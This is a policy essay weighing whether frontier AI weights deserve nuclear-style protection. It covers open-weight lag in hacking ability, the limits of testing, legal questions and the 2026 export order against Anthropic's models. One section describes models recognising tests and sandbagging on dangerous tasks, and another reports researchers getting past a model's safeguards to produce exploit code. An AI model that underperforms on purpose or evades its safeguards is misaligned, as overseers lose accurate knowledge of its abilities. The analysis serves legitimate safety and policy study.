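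The lag looks longer for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, including some that would normally take an expert with ten years' experience, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a small company, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so open-weight models were catching up.

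Other estimates are similar. According to The Decoder, a study by Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of six or seven months earlier.

| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
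| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures are averages or comparisons with particular models, so an exceptional model may keep its lead for longer. Epoch AI estimated that Claude Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models keep following that trend six or seven months behind, they would need 13 or 14 months to match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

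The lag can also differ greatly between dangerous and general abilities. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 32.2 percent overall, while top US models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, nearly caught up in general ability. It scored 55 on one widely used index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot released the model's weights on November 5 (TechNode, 2026, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*), about two months after OpenAI released Astra.

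That doesn't mean anyone can now download Astra's hacking ability. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the training material and said it didn't want to release open weights that pushed the limits of hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified this, and the filtered model still did better than Kimi K3. If other developers also filter their open models, secret weights may stay more dangerous than open ones for longer, even as the gap in general ability closes.

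But free models can already do real harm. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public, but users hadn't yet received them. Someone who only wants to exploit flaws like these doesn't need to steal a frontier model.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose a stolen model would add the same small risk every month for two years if no open-weight model matched it. If one matches it after four months, the theft adds risk for only four of the 24 months, or one sixth of the total. The table applies this to the illustration, assuming its five added deaths are a two-year total.

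| Lead over open-weight models | Share of the two-year risk | Added expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8% | 0.4 |
| 4 months | 17% | 0.8 |
| 7 months | 29% | 1.5 |
| 14 months | 58% | 2.9 |

With a four-month lead, the expected toll falls to only a third of the rocket launcher's 2.5. That is less than one death, so shooting the thief would take more lives than it saved. The weights are more dangerous than the rocket launcher only with the 14-month lead, and the invented inputs could easily be wrong by more than the difference between the two tolls.

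The lead is counted from when the developer finishes the model, so a later theft gives the thief less of it. With a four-month lead, a thief who copies a three-month-old model gets one month of advantage over people who wait for the free version.

The risk also probably varies from month to month. In hacking, most of it probably comes early, before defenders have used the new model to find and fix their own flaws. A four-month lead could then account for much more than one sixth of the danger. A biological attack might take a year or more to prepare, so a group that stole a model in January could still be growing cells when an equally good free model came out in May. The theft would have given it at most a four-month head start. That could matter a great deal if the authorities caught the group in the meantime, or it could hardly matter at all.

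### Errors in testing

All of this assumes that testers know what a model can do. They often underestimate it, because a model's score depends on how much computing time it gets, which tools it has and how well people instruct it. Getting the best performance out of a model is called elicitation. The Decoder reported that in the Lyptus study, with a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens, the same model could handle tasks that take a human 10.5 hours.

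Even ten million tokens can be far too few to show what a model can do. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. A tester who stopped at ten million would probably have concluded that the model couldn't complete it.

Elicitation also affects estimates of the open-weight lag. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. If so, those models are closer to the frontier than its figures suggest, and stealing frontier weights would add less to what is already openly available.

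Tests can also exaggerate the danger, and written biology questions probably do. Zero Energy was a small network with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organizations now rely on.

A harder problem is that models can sometimes recognize a test. Test questions often look artificial, and a capable model may write in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. It could then behave more safely than it would for a thief, or deliberately underperform on dangerous tasks, which researchers call "sandbagging". Researchers have shown that a model can follow instructions to fail dangerous questions while answering ordinary ones well. Testers can make sandbagging harder by using realistic tasks. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on correct answers, which tends to bring out abilities it already has, but neither method rules out hidden abilities.

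Recognition can also cause mistakes in the other direction. A model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack more freely than it would if it knew the target was real. This may explain some of the incidents of summer 2026.

The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean. Its interest in releasing the model gives it a reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that compared developers' reports with a common standard for reporting chemical and biological tests and found that none met it. They also criticize earlier assessments by OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on expert opinion without control groups or thresholds fixed in advance. Their own study avoided those faults, but several of the researchers work for Amazon, which made the model they tested.

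### What independent confirmation would require

A single positive result can be weak evidence of danger even when the test is good. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test is right about 90 percent of the dangerous models and 90 percent of the safe ones. It will flag 45 of the dangerous models and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so only 45 of the 140 flagged models, or about a third, are dangerous. A positive result is a good reason to add safeguards, but in this example a flagged model is still more likely to be safe than dangerous.

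If a second team that is also right 90 percent of the time tests the 140 flagged models, it will flag about 50 of them, and about 41 of those, or 81 percent, will be dangerous. But this improvement depends on the second team making different mistakes from the first. If it uses the same questions, tools and grading guide, it may repeat the first team's mistakes.

Confirmation good enough to support a designation would probably need:

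- testers whose pay and future work do not depend on the developer's approval;
- access to the exact version that a thief might steal, without safeguards, and permission to train it further;
- a computing budget as large as a serious thief's;
- passing and failing scores that the testers set before they see any results;
- graders who don't know which work involved the model;
- a comparison with the best open-weight model of the day.

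Gupta and colleagues distinguish a preliminary signal from a confirmed risk. If Amazon had treated expert-level instruction as proof, it would have counted all four weapons fields as dangerous, although only the radiological one passed its full test.

Governments can already do some of this for hacking. On July 23, a few days before Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights, AISI and CAISI published their test results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The tests included turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a separate assessment, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. A commander deciding whether to guard a secret model would need this kind of comparison.

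### How often to test again

Testers would have to repeat the comparison often, because both sides change. Better tools and longer running times can make an old model more capable than it looked, and a new open-weight release can remove most of the reason for guarding the old one. If an open-weight model catches up after four months, a classification that officials review once a year will be out of date for eight months. With the two-year interval that the law allows for the select agent list, it could be out of date for twenty months.

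A three-month expiration date would fit the current lag better, with an extra review whenever a developer releases a leading open-weight model. Four such models came out in less than five months, starting with GLM-5.2 in June 2026, continuing with Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, and ending with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

This schedule is realistic for hacking tests, which take days or weeks, but not for laboratory trials. Active Site's trial took about eight months from its start to the publication of its results, twice the four-month lag. By the time a similar trial showed that a model gave real help with a biological weapon, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model. While the model was still secret and well ahead of downloadable ones, officials would have to rely on exam scores, written attack plans and expert opinion. That evidence may be enough to require better security, but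 a commander would still not know whether a thief could make the weapon.

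## The case for treating weights like nuclear material, and the case against

Building a secure data center takes years, while AI models improve in months. Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that this is a reason to start now. If he is right, a government that waits for conclusive laboratory trials will begin protecting dangerous models too late. Arnold, a political scientist, thinks the leading AI labs are more like "private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs" than ordinary companies.

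His comparison is part of a longer argument, which has five premises:

1. Some frontier weights would let a thief add greatly to the risk of mass death.
2. Nobody can undo a theft of weights.
3. The law already guards some things, such as plutonium, solely because of what they could do in the wrong hands.
4. Like cases deserve like treatment.
5. Designating weights as inherently dangerous property would reduce theft.

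If all five are true, the government should protect the most dangerous weights much as it protects plutonium. The fifth is easy to overlook, but a label that prevented no thefts would expose people to armed guards without any benefit.

### Who holds these premises

The clearest statement of the first two premises is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. It warns that if weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction became public, they would be "irreversibly proliferated", and terrorists could use them indefinitely.

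The best-known nuclear comparison in AI policy is a proposal that governments treat AI chips like enriched uranium. It compares weights to secret information about how to make weapons. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count and locate them, which is much harder with a file. US law draws a similar line between nuclear material and nuclear secrets. The comparison therefore supports secrecy and staff vetting for weights, but gives little support for applying the rules for plutonium to them.

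Arnold comes closest to holding the fourth and fifth premises. He would leave low-risk models mostly alone and require safety tests and some secrecy for the middle group. For high-risk models, he wants government-audited data centers, federal clearances for staff, and a classification system that makes the models state secrets. He doesn't discuss deadly force. He worries most that China will gain military and economic dominance through theft, which is a different danger from the one in the Pentagon's definition of inherently dangerous property. A stolen model could be enormously valuable to a rival state without putting anyone's life at immediate risk, so it fits better in the directive's class of assets vital to national security.

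Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants even stronger protection. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* called for data centers cut off from outside networks, with physical security like that of the most secure military bases. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to secure a lab against a superpower. They say that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies, and that many other researchers there would also struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would send much of the country's talent abroad. Hendrycks and colleagues would settle for security that stops well-resourced terrorists and insiders who want to leak a model on principle.

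Under the Pentagon's definition, terrorists are probably the right thieves to worry about, since they are more likely than a superpower to use a stolen model to kill people.

### Weights need hardware and skill

A file of weights can't hurt anyone by itself. A thief needs chips to run it, and usually needs some skill, equipment and materials to do harm with its help. People who make the nuclear comparison can reply that a lump of uranium isn't a bomb either, and the law protects it anyway.

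The reply is fair, but uranium is the hardest part of a bomb to get, so a group that stole enough of it would have overcome its biggest obstacle. In biology, stolen weights would provide only advice, and the large trial of novices suggests that the remaining obstacles stop nearly everyone.

The comparison works better for cyber attacks, because GPT-6 Astra's weights could supply most of the skill that a ransomware gang lacks. But the first premise is about mass death, and ransomware has killed people a few at a time. Weights that might contribute to a pandemic could threaten more lives, but they supply only one of several ingredients, so they are less like uranium, the ingredient a bomb-maker is missing. A model that could replace the one specialist a weapons team couldn't recruit would satisfy the premise much better, but no developer has announced one.

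Controls on chips could weaken the premise further. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that anyone selling high-end chips should need a license naming the chips and the buyer, and that buyers should report resales. They also suggest changing the chips' built-in software in two ways:

- A chip could estimate its own location from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. This would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify the country, and the chip could switch itself off in the wrong one.
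- A chip could need regular permission from its supplier to keep working, so that the supplier could disable a stolen or smuggled one.

Stolen weights would be useless without working chips. These measures should make it harder to assemble thousands of chips in secret, but a thief may need only a dozen and can rent them by the hour from a company that bought them legally. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the software changes wouldn't give perfect security.

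### Substitutes appear within months

The second premise is true, and it applies more strongly to weights than to uranium, because police who recover a stolen drive can't tell how many copies the thief made.

But even if stolen weights can never be recovered, the theft doesn't necessarily increase danger permanently, because open-weight models have been catching up to frontier models within roughly four to seven months. Uranium doesn't lose its importance in this way, because nobody gives it away.

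Two replies limit the force of this objection. A thief can do lasting damage during those few months by releasing a pathogen, for example, or by installing hidden access to a power company's network and using it years later. The thief might also publish the weights, and then everyone would get the model early. Suppose that 20 groups would like to misuse a certain model, that only one of them can steal it, and that an equal open-weight model will appear in four months. If the thief keeps the model, one group has it for four extra months, which makes 4 group-months of danger. If he publishes it, all 20 groups have it for those months, which makes 80. (I have invented these numbers to show the calculation.)

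Hendrycks and colleagues therefore think the public release of such weights may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They note that some people inside AI companies believe everyone should have unrestricted access to the technology. This is a problem for the deadly-force rule, because the most damaging thief could be an unarmed engineer who means well.

### Most uses are beneficial

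People use model weights to write software, study for exams and look for new drugs, and hardly anyone uses them to plan an attack, so it seems odd to class them with rockets and nerve agents. The civil liberties group CDT (2024) told the US government that open models are likely to bring a wide variety of benefits, much as open-source software has.

Something can be useful and still be classed as inherently dangerous property, though. Uranium fuels power stations, and researchers need dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines. A company could also keep its weights under armed guard to prevent theft and still sell access to the model to millions of customers, who would notice no difference.

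The objection has more force against the other parts of nuclear status. If holding dangerous weights required a license, or if the government made them state secrets as Arnold suggests, outside researchers would find it harder to study a model, and its developer might never be allowed to publish it. These losses would grow if officials classified models too readily.

The third premise is also weak because nearly all its examples are materials or weapons. Weights are more like these than like a blueprint when the model can carry out an attack by itself, as Astra can, but so far there is good evidence of this ability only for hacking.

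### The record of controls on intangible goods

Export controls on software and data, which people can copy, have historically fared "far worse" than controls on physical goods, according to Sherman (2026) in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*.

Encryption is a famous example of software regulated as a weapon. In the early 1990s the US government put strong encryption software on the Munitions List, alongside actual weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to put his encryption program, Snuffle, online. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) explains that the rules required him to register as an arms dealer and get a license first. He sued, and a federal judge ruled that his code was speech. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to a list with far fewer restrictions.

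In June 2026 the government tried something similar with AI. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam reports, so it turned both models off for everyone. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the order could have achieved little even with better checks, because users can easily disguise their location and an American could legally ask the model a question and forward the answer to a foreigner. An essay for the Harvard Law Review also questions the order's legal basis, since it is unclear whether letting someone use a model on a company's own servers counts as exporting it.

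This is a poor record, but it concerns a different task. Bernstein wanted to publish his own work and Anthropic wanted to serve its customers, so in both cases the government was trying to stop an owner from sharing something. A company with secret weights already wants to protect them from thieves, so a duty to do so would mostly match its own interests. Encryption was also easy to replace, because one student could write a good program. Far fewer people can train a frontier model, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, although some of them then give the weights away.

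The legal power to control software isn't in much doubt either. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* notes that export rules have long covered software and electronic transmissions, but officials built them around separate transfers of identifiable items. Sending a file of weights to a company abroad is such a transfer, unlike answering a customer's question. We can learn a good deal from the June order about how hard it is to control access to a hosted model, but little about whether a company can keep a file safe.

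### Guards can't see a file being copied

Armed guards protect a place, but model weights can leave it without anyone physically carrying anything out. The table lists six ways a model, or much of its value, could get out.

| Route | What a guard would see | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| An outside hacker copies the weights over the internet | Nothing | Encryption and limits on outgoing data |
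| An employee sends them out from his desk | A man working | Requiring a second person's approval for access |
| An employee carries out a drive | A man going home | Blocking removable drives and searching people at the exit |
| Armed intruders seize the servers | An assault | Guards, police and encryption |
| Foreign officials press a traveling researcher for secrets | Nothing | Keeping the weights and research off staff laptops |
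| A customer trains another model on the answers | Nothing | Watching for unusual accounts |

Deadly force could help stop an armed assault or an employee leaving with the weights on a drive. But intruders in an armed assault threaten people's lives, so guards may already shoot to defend themselves and others. Labeling the weights "inherently dangerous property" would matter mainly for the unarmed employee, and a company can prevent that theft by making sure none of its machines can write the weights to a drive.

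Supporters of armed protection can reply that the other measures depend on guards, because without them a thief could walk in and attach equipment to a server, however good the encryption on the network. Strong physical security would also push thieves toward stealing weights over the internet, where a company can limit how fast data leaves.

Limits on outgoing traffic can be surprisingly effective, because model weights are far larger than the text a model sends to customers. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte of weights takes a little over two hours to copy. But suppose a group of servers sends customers a million answers a day, averaging 5 kilobytes each, for a total of 5 gigabytes. If the company capped the servers' outgoing traffic at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who used all the spare capacity would need 200 days to copy the file. By then an open-weight model might well have caught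 up. Compressing the weights to half their size would cut the time to 100 days, but the company would have all that time to notice that its servers were always at their limit. Real traffic is less regular than this, and an intruder who controlled the equipment that enforces the cap could remove it.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a stranger defense, in which a company announces that it has hidden backdoors in its weights. A thief who ran the model might expose his own systems. The announcement could even be a bluff. Nobody can protect plutonium this way. The defense would cost almost nothing, although customers might wonder what the backdoors could do to them.

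The fifth premise is therefore partly true. Strong security would prevent many thefts, and a designation might persuade a company or Congress to pay for it. But most of the benefit would come from encryption and access limits, which don't require permission to use deadly force.

### Weights and the First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and some lawyers think it limits what the government can do about AI models. The amendment doesn't excuse a person who breaks into a building because he wants to publish what he takes, so labeling weights inherently dangerous property raises hardly any free-speech problem. The problem arises when the government restricts owners, for example by requiring a developer to get a license before publishing its own weights.

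Most writers who have considered weights specifically doubt that they are speech. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written in 2024 about a California bill that the governor later vetoed, argues that a training process, rather than a human, produces the weights, and that no human can read them to find out what they mean. A rule about weights therefore targets what they do. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, similarly contrasts weights with source code, which programmers use to explain ideas to each other.

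Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, reached much the same conclusion about weights. He thought a model's algorithms or outputs might get some protection, but that this would not prevent regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researcher Aaron Scher supervised the work, describes the paper as a starting point on a subject outside the team's expertise.

The court decisions leave room for doubt. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but its decision covered only source code, not object code, the machine-readable form that weights resemble more closely. The court then withdrew the opinion for a rehearing that never finished, as SAN notes. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech but found that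 the order targeted what the program did.

Courts usually test a rule like this by "intermediate scrutiny". The government must show that the rule serves an important purpose unrelated to suppressing ideas, and that it doesn't restrict speech much more than necessary. Preventing mass death is plainly an important purpose. But a rule aimed at the content of speech faces "strict scrutiny", which the government usually fails.

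A model's answers raise a harder First Amendment problem than its weights because they are made of words. Salib's *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024) argues that an answer expresses neither the user's thoughts nor the developer's, so it isn't anyone's protected speech. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues the opposite, partly on the basis of people's right to receive information. Another article in Lawfare warns that courts may strike down laws if lawmakers aren't careful about which part of an AI system they regulate.

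The June export order gave free-speech advocates a concrete example. The Eternally Radical Idea's *Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026) called the order a prior restraint or a licensing system, and objected that the government hadn't told the public what the threat was or which law it was using.

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections regardless. When Maryland required film distributors to get a censor's approval, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) that the censor had to decide quickly, that a court had to be able to review the decision promptly, and that the censor had the burden of proof. In other cases, the Court has required licensing officials to follow clear standards.

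A license for publishing weights could follow the same pattern. The law would list the dangerous abilities in advance, and an official who wanted to block a release would have a few weeks to convince a judge with test results. This seems a small burden compared with the years of litigation it would avoid, and it would be good practice even if weights turned out to have no protection. But some of the test results might be dangerous to publish, so the judge would probably have to see those in private.

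### Nuclear duties that would work well for weights

Nuclear status brings a whole set of duties and powers, and the government could adopt some for weights without the others.

Of the rules for nuclear material, security duties carry over best to model weights. The NRC describes the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to resist and leaves the owner to show that it can. A regulator could do the same for AI companies, using something like RAND's list of potential attackers. The measures would be different, because protecting weights depends more on software than on fences. Arnold cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that described how hackers could work out a small model's architecture just from how much power its hardware uses. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend simpler steps, such as closing the blinds during company presentations and giving access to the weights only to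 people who need it.

**Vetting** also works, if the company keeps the number of people who need it small. Hendrycks and colleagues want the government to help companies check job applicants and to relax anti-discrimination laws that discourage thorough checks. They also propose sharing information about fired employees who posed a serious security risk. A false suspicion could then ruin someone's career unless that person could appeal. Most researchers don't need to copy the weights. They can run experiments on a model through software that never gives them the file, so a company could require clearances for only a few dozen people and keep its foreign researchers.

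**Penalties for theft** would fill a gap in federal law. Stealing trade secrets is already punishable by up to ten years in prison, or fifteen if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. But the ordinary offense requires intent to benefit someone economically, so someone who published the weights on principle might argue that it doesn't apply. A law like the nuclear one, which punishes unlicensed possession whatever the motive, would cover that person. It wouldn't do much about foreign spies, and Arnold complains that prosecutions catch them only after they have got in.

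Theft reports would probably be more useful for weights than for plutonium. If hospitals and software companies knew within hours that someone had stolen a powerful hacking model, they could patch their software faster and watch their networks more closely. California's rule requires a report only after a theft has led to death or injury, which is much too late. But the one-hour deadline for reporting nuclear theft starts when someone discovers the theft, and a company may not discover for months that someone has copied a file.

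### Duties that would work only in part

**Licenses to possess** dangerous weights are practical while only a handful of companies and their cloud providers hold them. Once an equally capable model is free to download, the government would have to license or prosecute everyone who had it. Meyers (2026) asks in *Where the Weight Lies* whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. The license requirement for a secret model would have to end once an open model matched its capabilities.

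The usual federal rulemaking process is also slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major rule before an agency proposes it, and up to 90 more before it becomes final. With 60 days for public comment in between, the process can total 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. A regulator who used it to list each dangerous model would often finish after an open-weight model had matched the listed one. Congress could allow a faster process, and emergencies and military matters already qualify for exceptions.

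**Export controls** work better for file transfers than for access to a hosted model. They could stop a developer from giving its weights to a foreign data center with poor security. CSIS's *Export Controls and Intangible Goods* concludes that future control systems will need better ways to handle goods that aren't physical.

Armed guards make sense at a site that holds a complete copy of a very dangerous model, because somebody has to stop intruders from reaching the machines. But plutonium stays in a few vaults, while a company with millions of customers may run its model in many data centers, some owned by other companies. Protecting them all like plutonium plants would be extremely expensive, and leaving one unprotected would waste most of the money spent on the others. A requirement for armed guards therefore suits an unreleased model at one or two sites much better than a popular product.

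### Duties that would work badly

Nuclear material accounting detects theft by finding that material is missing. An inspector subtracts what a plant used and shipped from what it received, and investigates if the plant has less than that left. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Weights also can't be tracked by quantity, as uranium can. Half a file of weights may be almost useless to a thief, while a much smaller file can keep most of the model's ability if he rounds off the numbers, so the size of a suspicious transfer doesn't reveal whether he got everything. The best substitute for measuring quantity is a record of every machine that holds a copy, everyone who opens one and every use of the key that decrypts it. This tracks access rather than the weights themselves, and a hacker who takes over the system may be able to alter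 it. Ordinary accounting would work for chips, since each one is an object with a serial number.

**Lethal defense** is the part of the nuclear comparison that applies least well to model weights. The Energy Department's rule on plutonium thieves makes sense because plutonium is hard to get elsewhere and a guard can recover it by stopping the thief. But an equally good model may be free to download within months, and a thief with a network connection can make stolen weights unrecoverable in a few hours.

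The comparison still holds in one situation, when a thief is leaving with the only stolen copy of an unencrypted model, the model is far more capable than any freely available one, it would give some likely user the last thing he needs to kill people, and nothing short of deadly force can stop the thief. A guard would then have nearly as good a reason to shoot as one protecting plutonium. But the company could have prevented the situation by encrypting the file and blocking removable drives, and a government worried enough to authorize deadly force should have required both long before.

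## How a danger designation could come to protect commercial value

A company might want the government to class its weights as inherently dangerous property even if encryption and blocked drives would stop most thefts. Guards allowed to shoot would then be protecting an asset worth billions of dollars, perhaps partly at public expense. The company could also cite the designation when asking officials to restrict free models that compete with its own.

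A danger designation could come to protect commercial value without anyone lying, because the most dangerous weights are usually among the most valuable. A model that is good at finding flaws in a customer's software is also good at finding them in a hospital's. A list of the ten most dangerous models would probably overlap so much with a list of the ten most valuable that an outsider couldn't tell the lists apart. They would differ mainly in unusual cases, such as a university's small biology model that might be dangerous but worth almost nothing, or a model that makes advertisements and might be very valuable but threaten nobody.

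The developer also has most of the evidence, since it usually runs the tests and can often choose which results officials see. It has a reason to play down the danger if it wants to release a model and to play it up if it wants protection, and it may want both. It can consistently claim that its weights are too dangerous to lose and its product is safe to sell, because customers get the model with safeguards and a thief wouldn't, but outsiders would have trouble checking either claim.

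Secrecy can hide a mistake for decades. After a US Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia in 1948, the widows of three civilian engineers sued and asked for the accident report. The government refused because the plane had been testing secret equipment. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court accepted the refusal, although no judge had read the report. When the report became public about 50 years later, it described maintenance failures and contained very little about the equipment. A court later declined to find that the government had committed fraud, and officials may have believed the report was sensitive. But without the report, the widows could not show that the secrecy protected the Air Force from blame more than it protected the country.

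### From a phone call to an export order

In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5 without a license. Other companies had begun warning officials about the models the day before. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on June 9 with strong safeguards against hacking requests, and had limited Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

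*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic what it had found, and that on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies, which it didn't name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

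The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source close to Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and provided no details of the threat. President Trump approved the decision to cut off access, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

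In a formal letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the license requirement worldwide and "until further notice". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says he threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m. the company had turned both models off for everyone.

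Lutnick relied on two powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in an analysis on Mondaq (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets Commerce tell a single company that it needs a license if there is an unacceptable risk that an export will be used for military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia.

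Mayer Brown thought the public evidence of the models' hacking abilities gave the Commerce Department some factual basis for seeing that risk, but called a worldwide rule on those grounds unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had also said that using software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power.

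### Anthropic's objection and the government's retreat

That night, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow way around its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Amazon's report described. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

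Anthropic later tested the argument about other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had used only known flaws and flaws they had planted. Her opinion is useful, but Anthropic had given her the report.

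The administration's worry may have been broader than this. One official told Axios that no other company's model surpassed Mythos. If officials feared that a similar trick would unlock the rest of Mythos' abilities, Haiku's ability to reproduce one example would do little to reassure them. But they never published evidence that the trick unlocked those other abilities.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the conditions for lifting it. They also asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had held every model to the same standard.

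Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, answered some of these points at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that no other department had reviewed the order and that the law didn't require a review. Asked about Jassy, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had assessed the risk itself, and pointed to CAISI, its AI testing center. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what in CAISI's work would have justified an emergency order.

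The government lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick allowed more than 100 US institutions to use Mythos 5 but said nothing about Fable, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). On June 30 his department lifted the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government earlier access to future models.

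### Speed, evidence and motive

The government went from Jassy's call to a binding order in little more than a day. That left no time for the obvious check of trying the same requests on other models, though such speed would be right if criminals were about to use a model against hospitals. The public still knows about the evidence mostly from Anthropic, unnamed officials and the reviewer Anthropic chose.

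Amazon builds its own models, but it had a financial reason not to use the government against a competitor like Anthropic. It sells access to Anthropic's models, has invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, and plans to put in as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so an order that badly hurt Anthropic would also have cost Amazon money. Jassy could have been worried about hacking, eager to show officials that Amazon was responsible, or both. Nobody can judge the motives of the other callers without knowing who they were.

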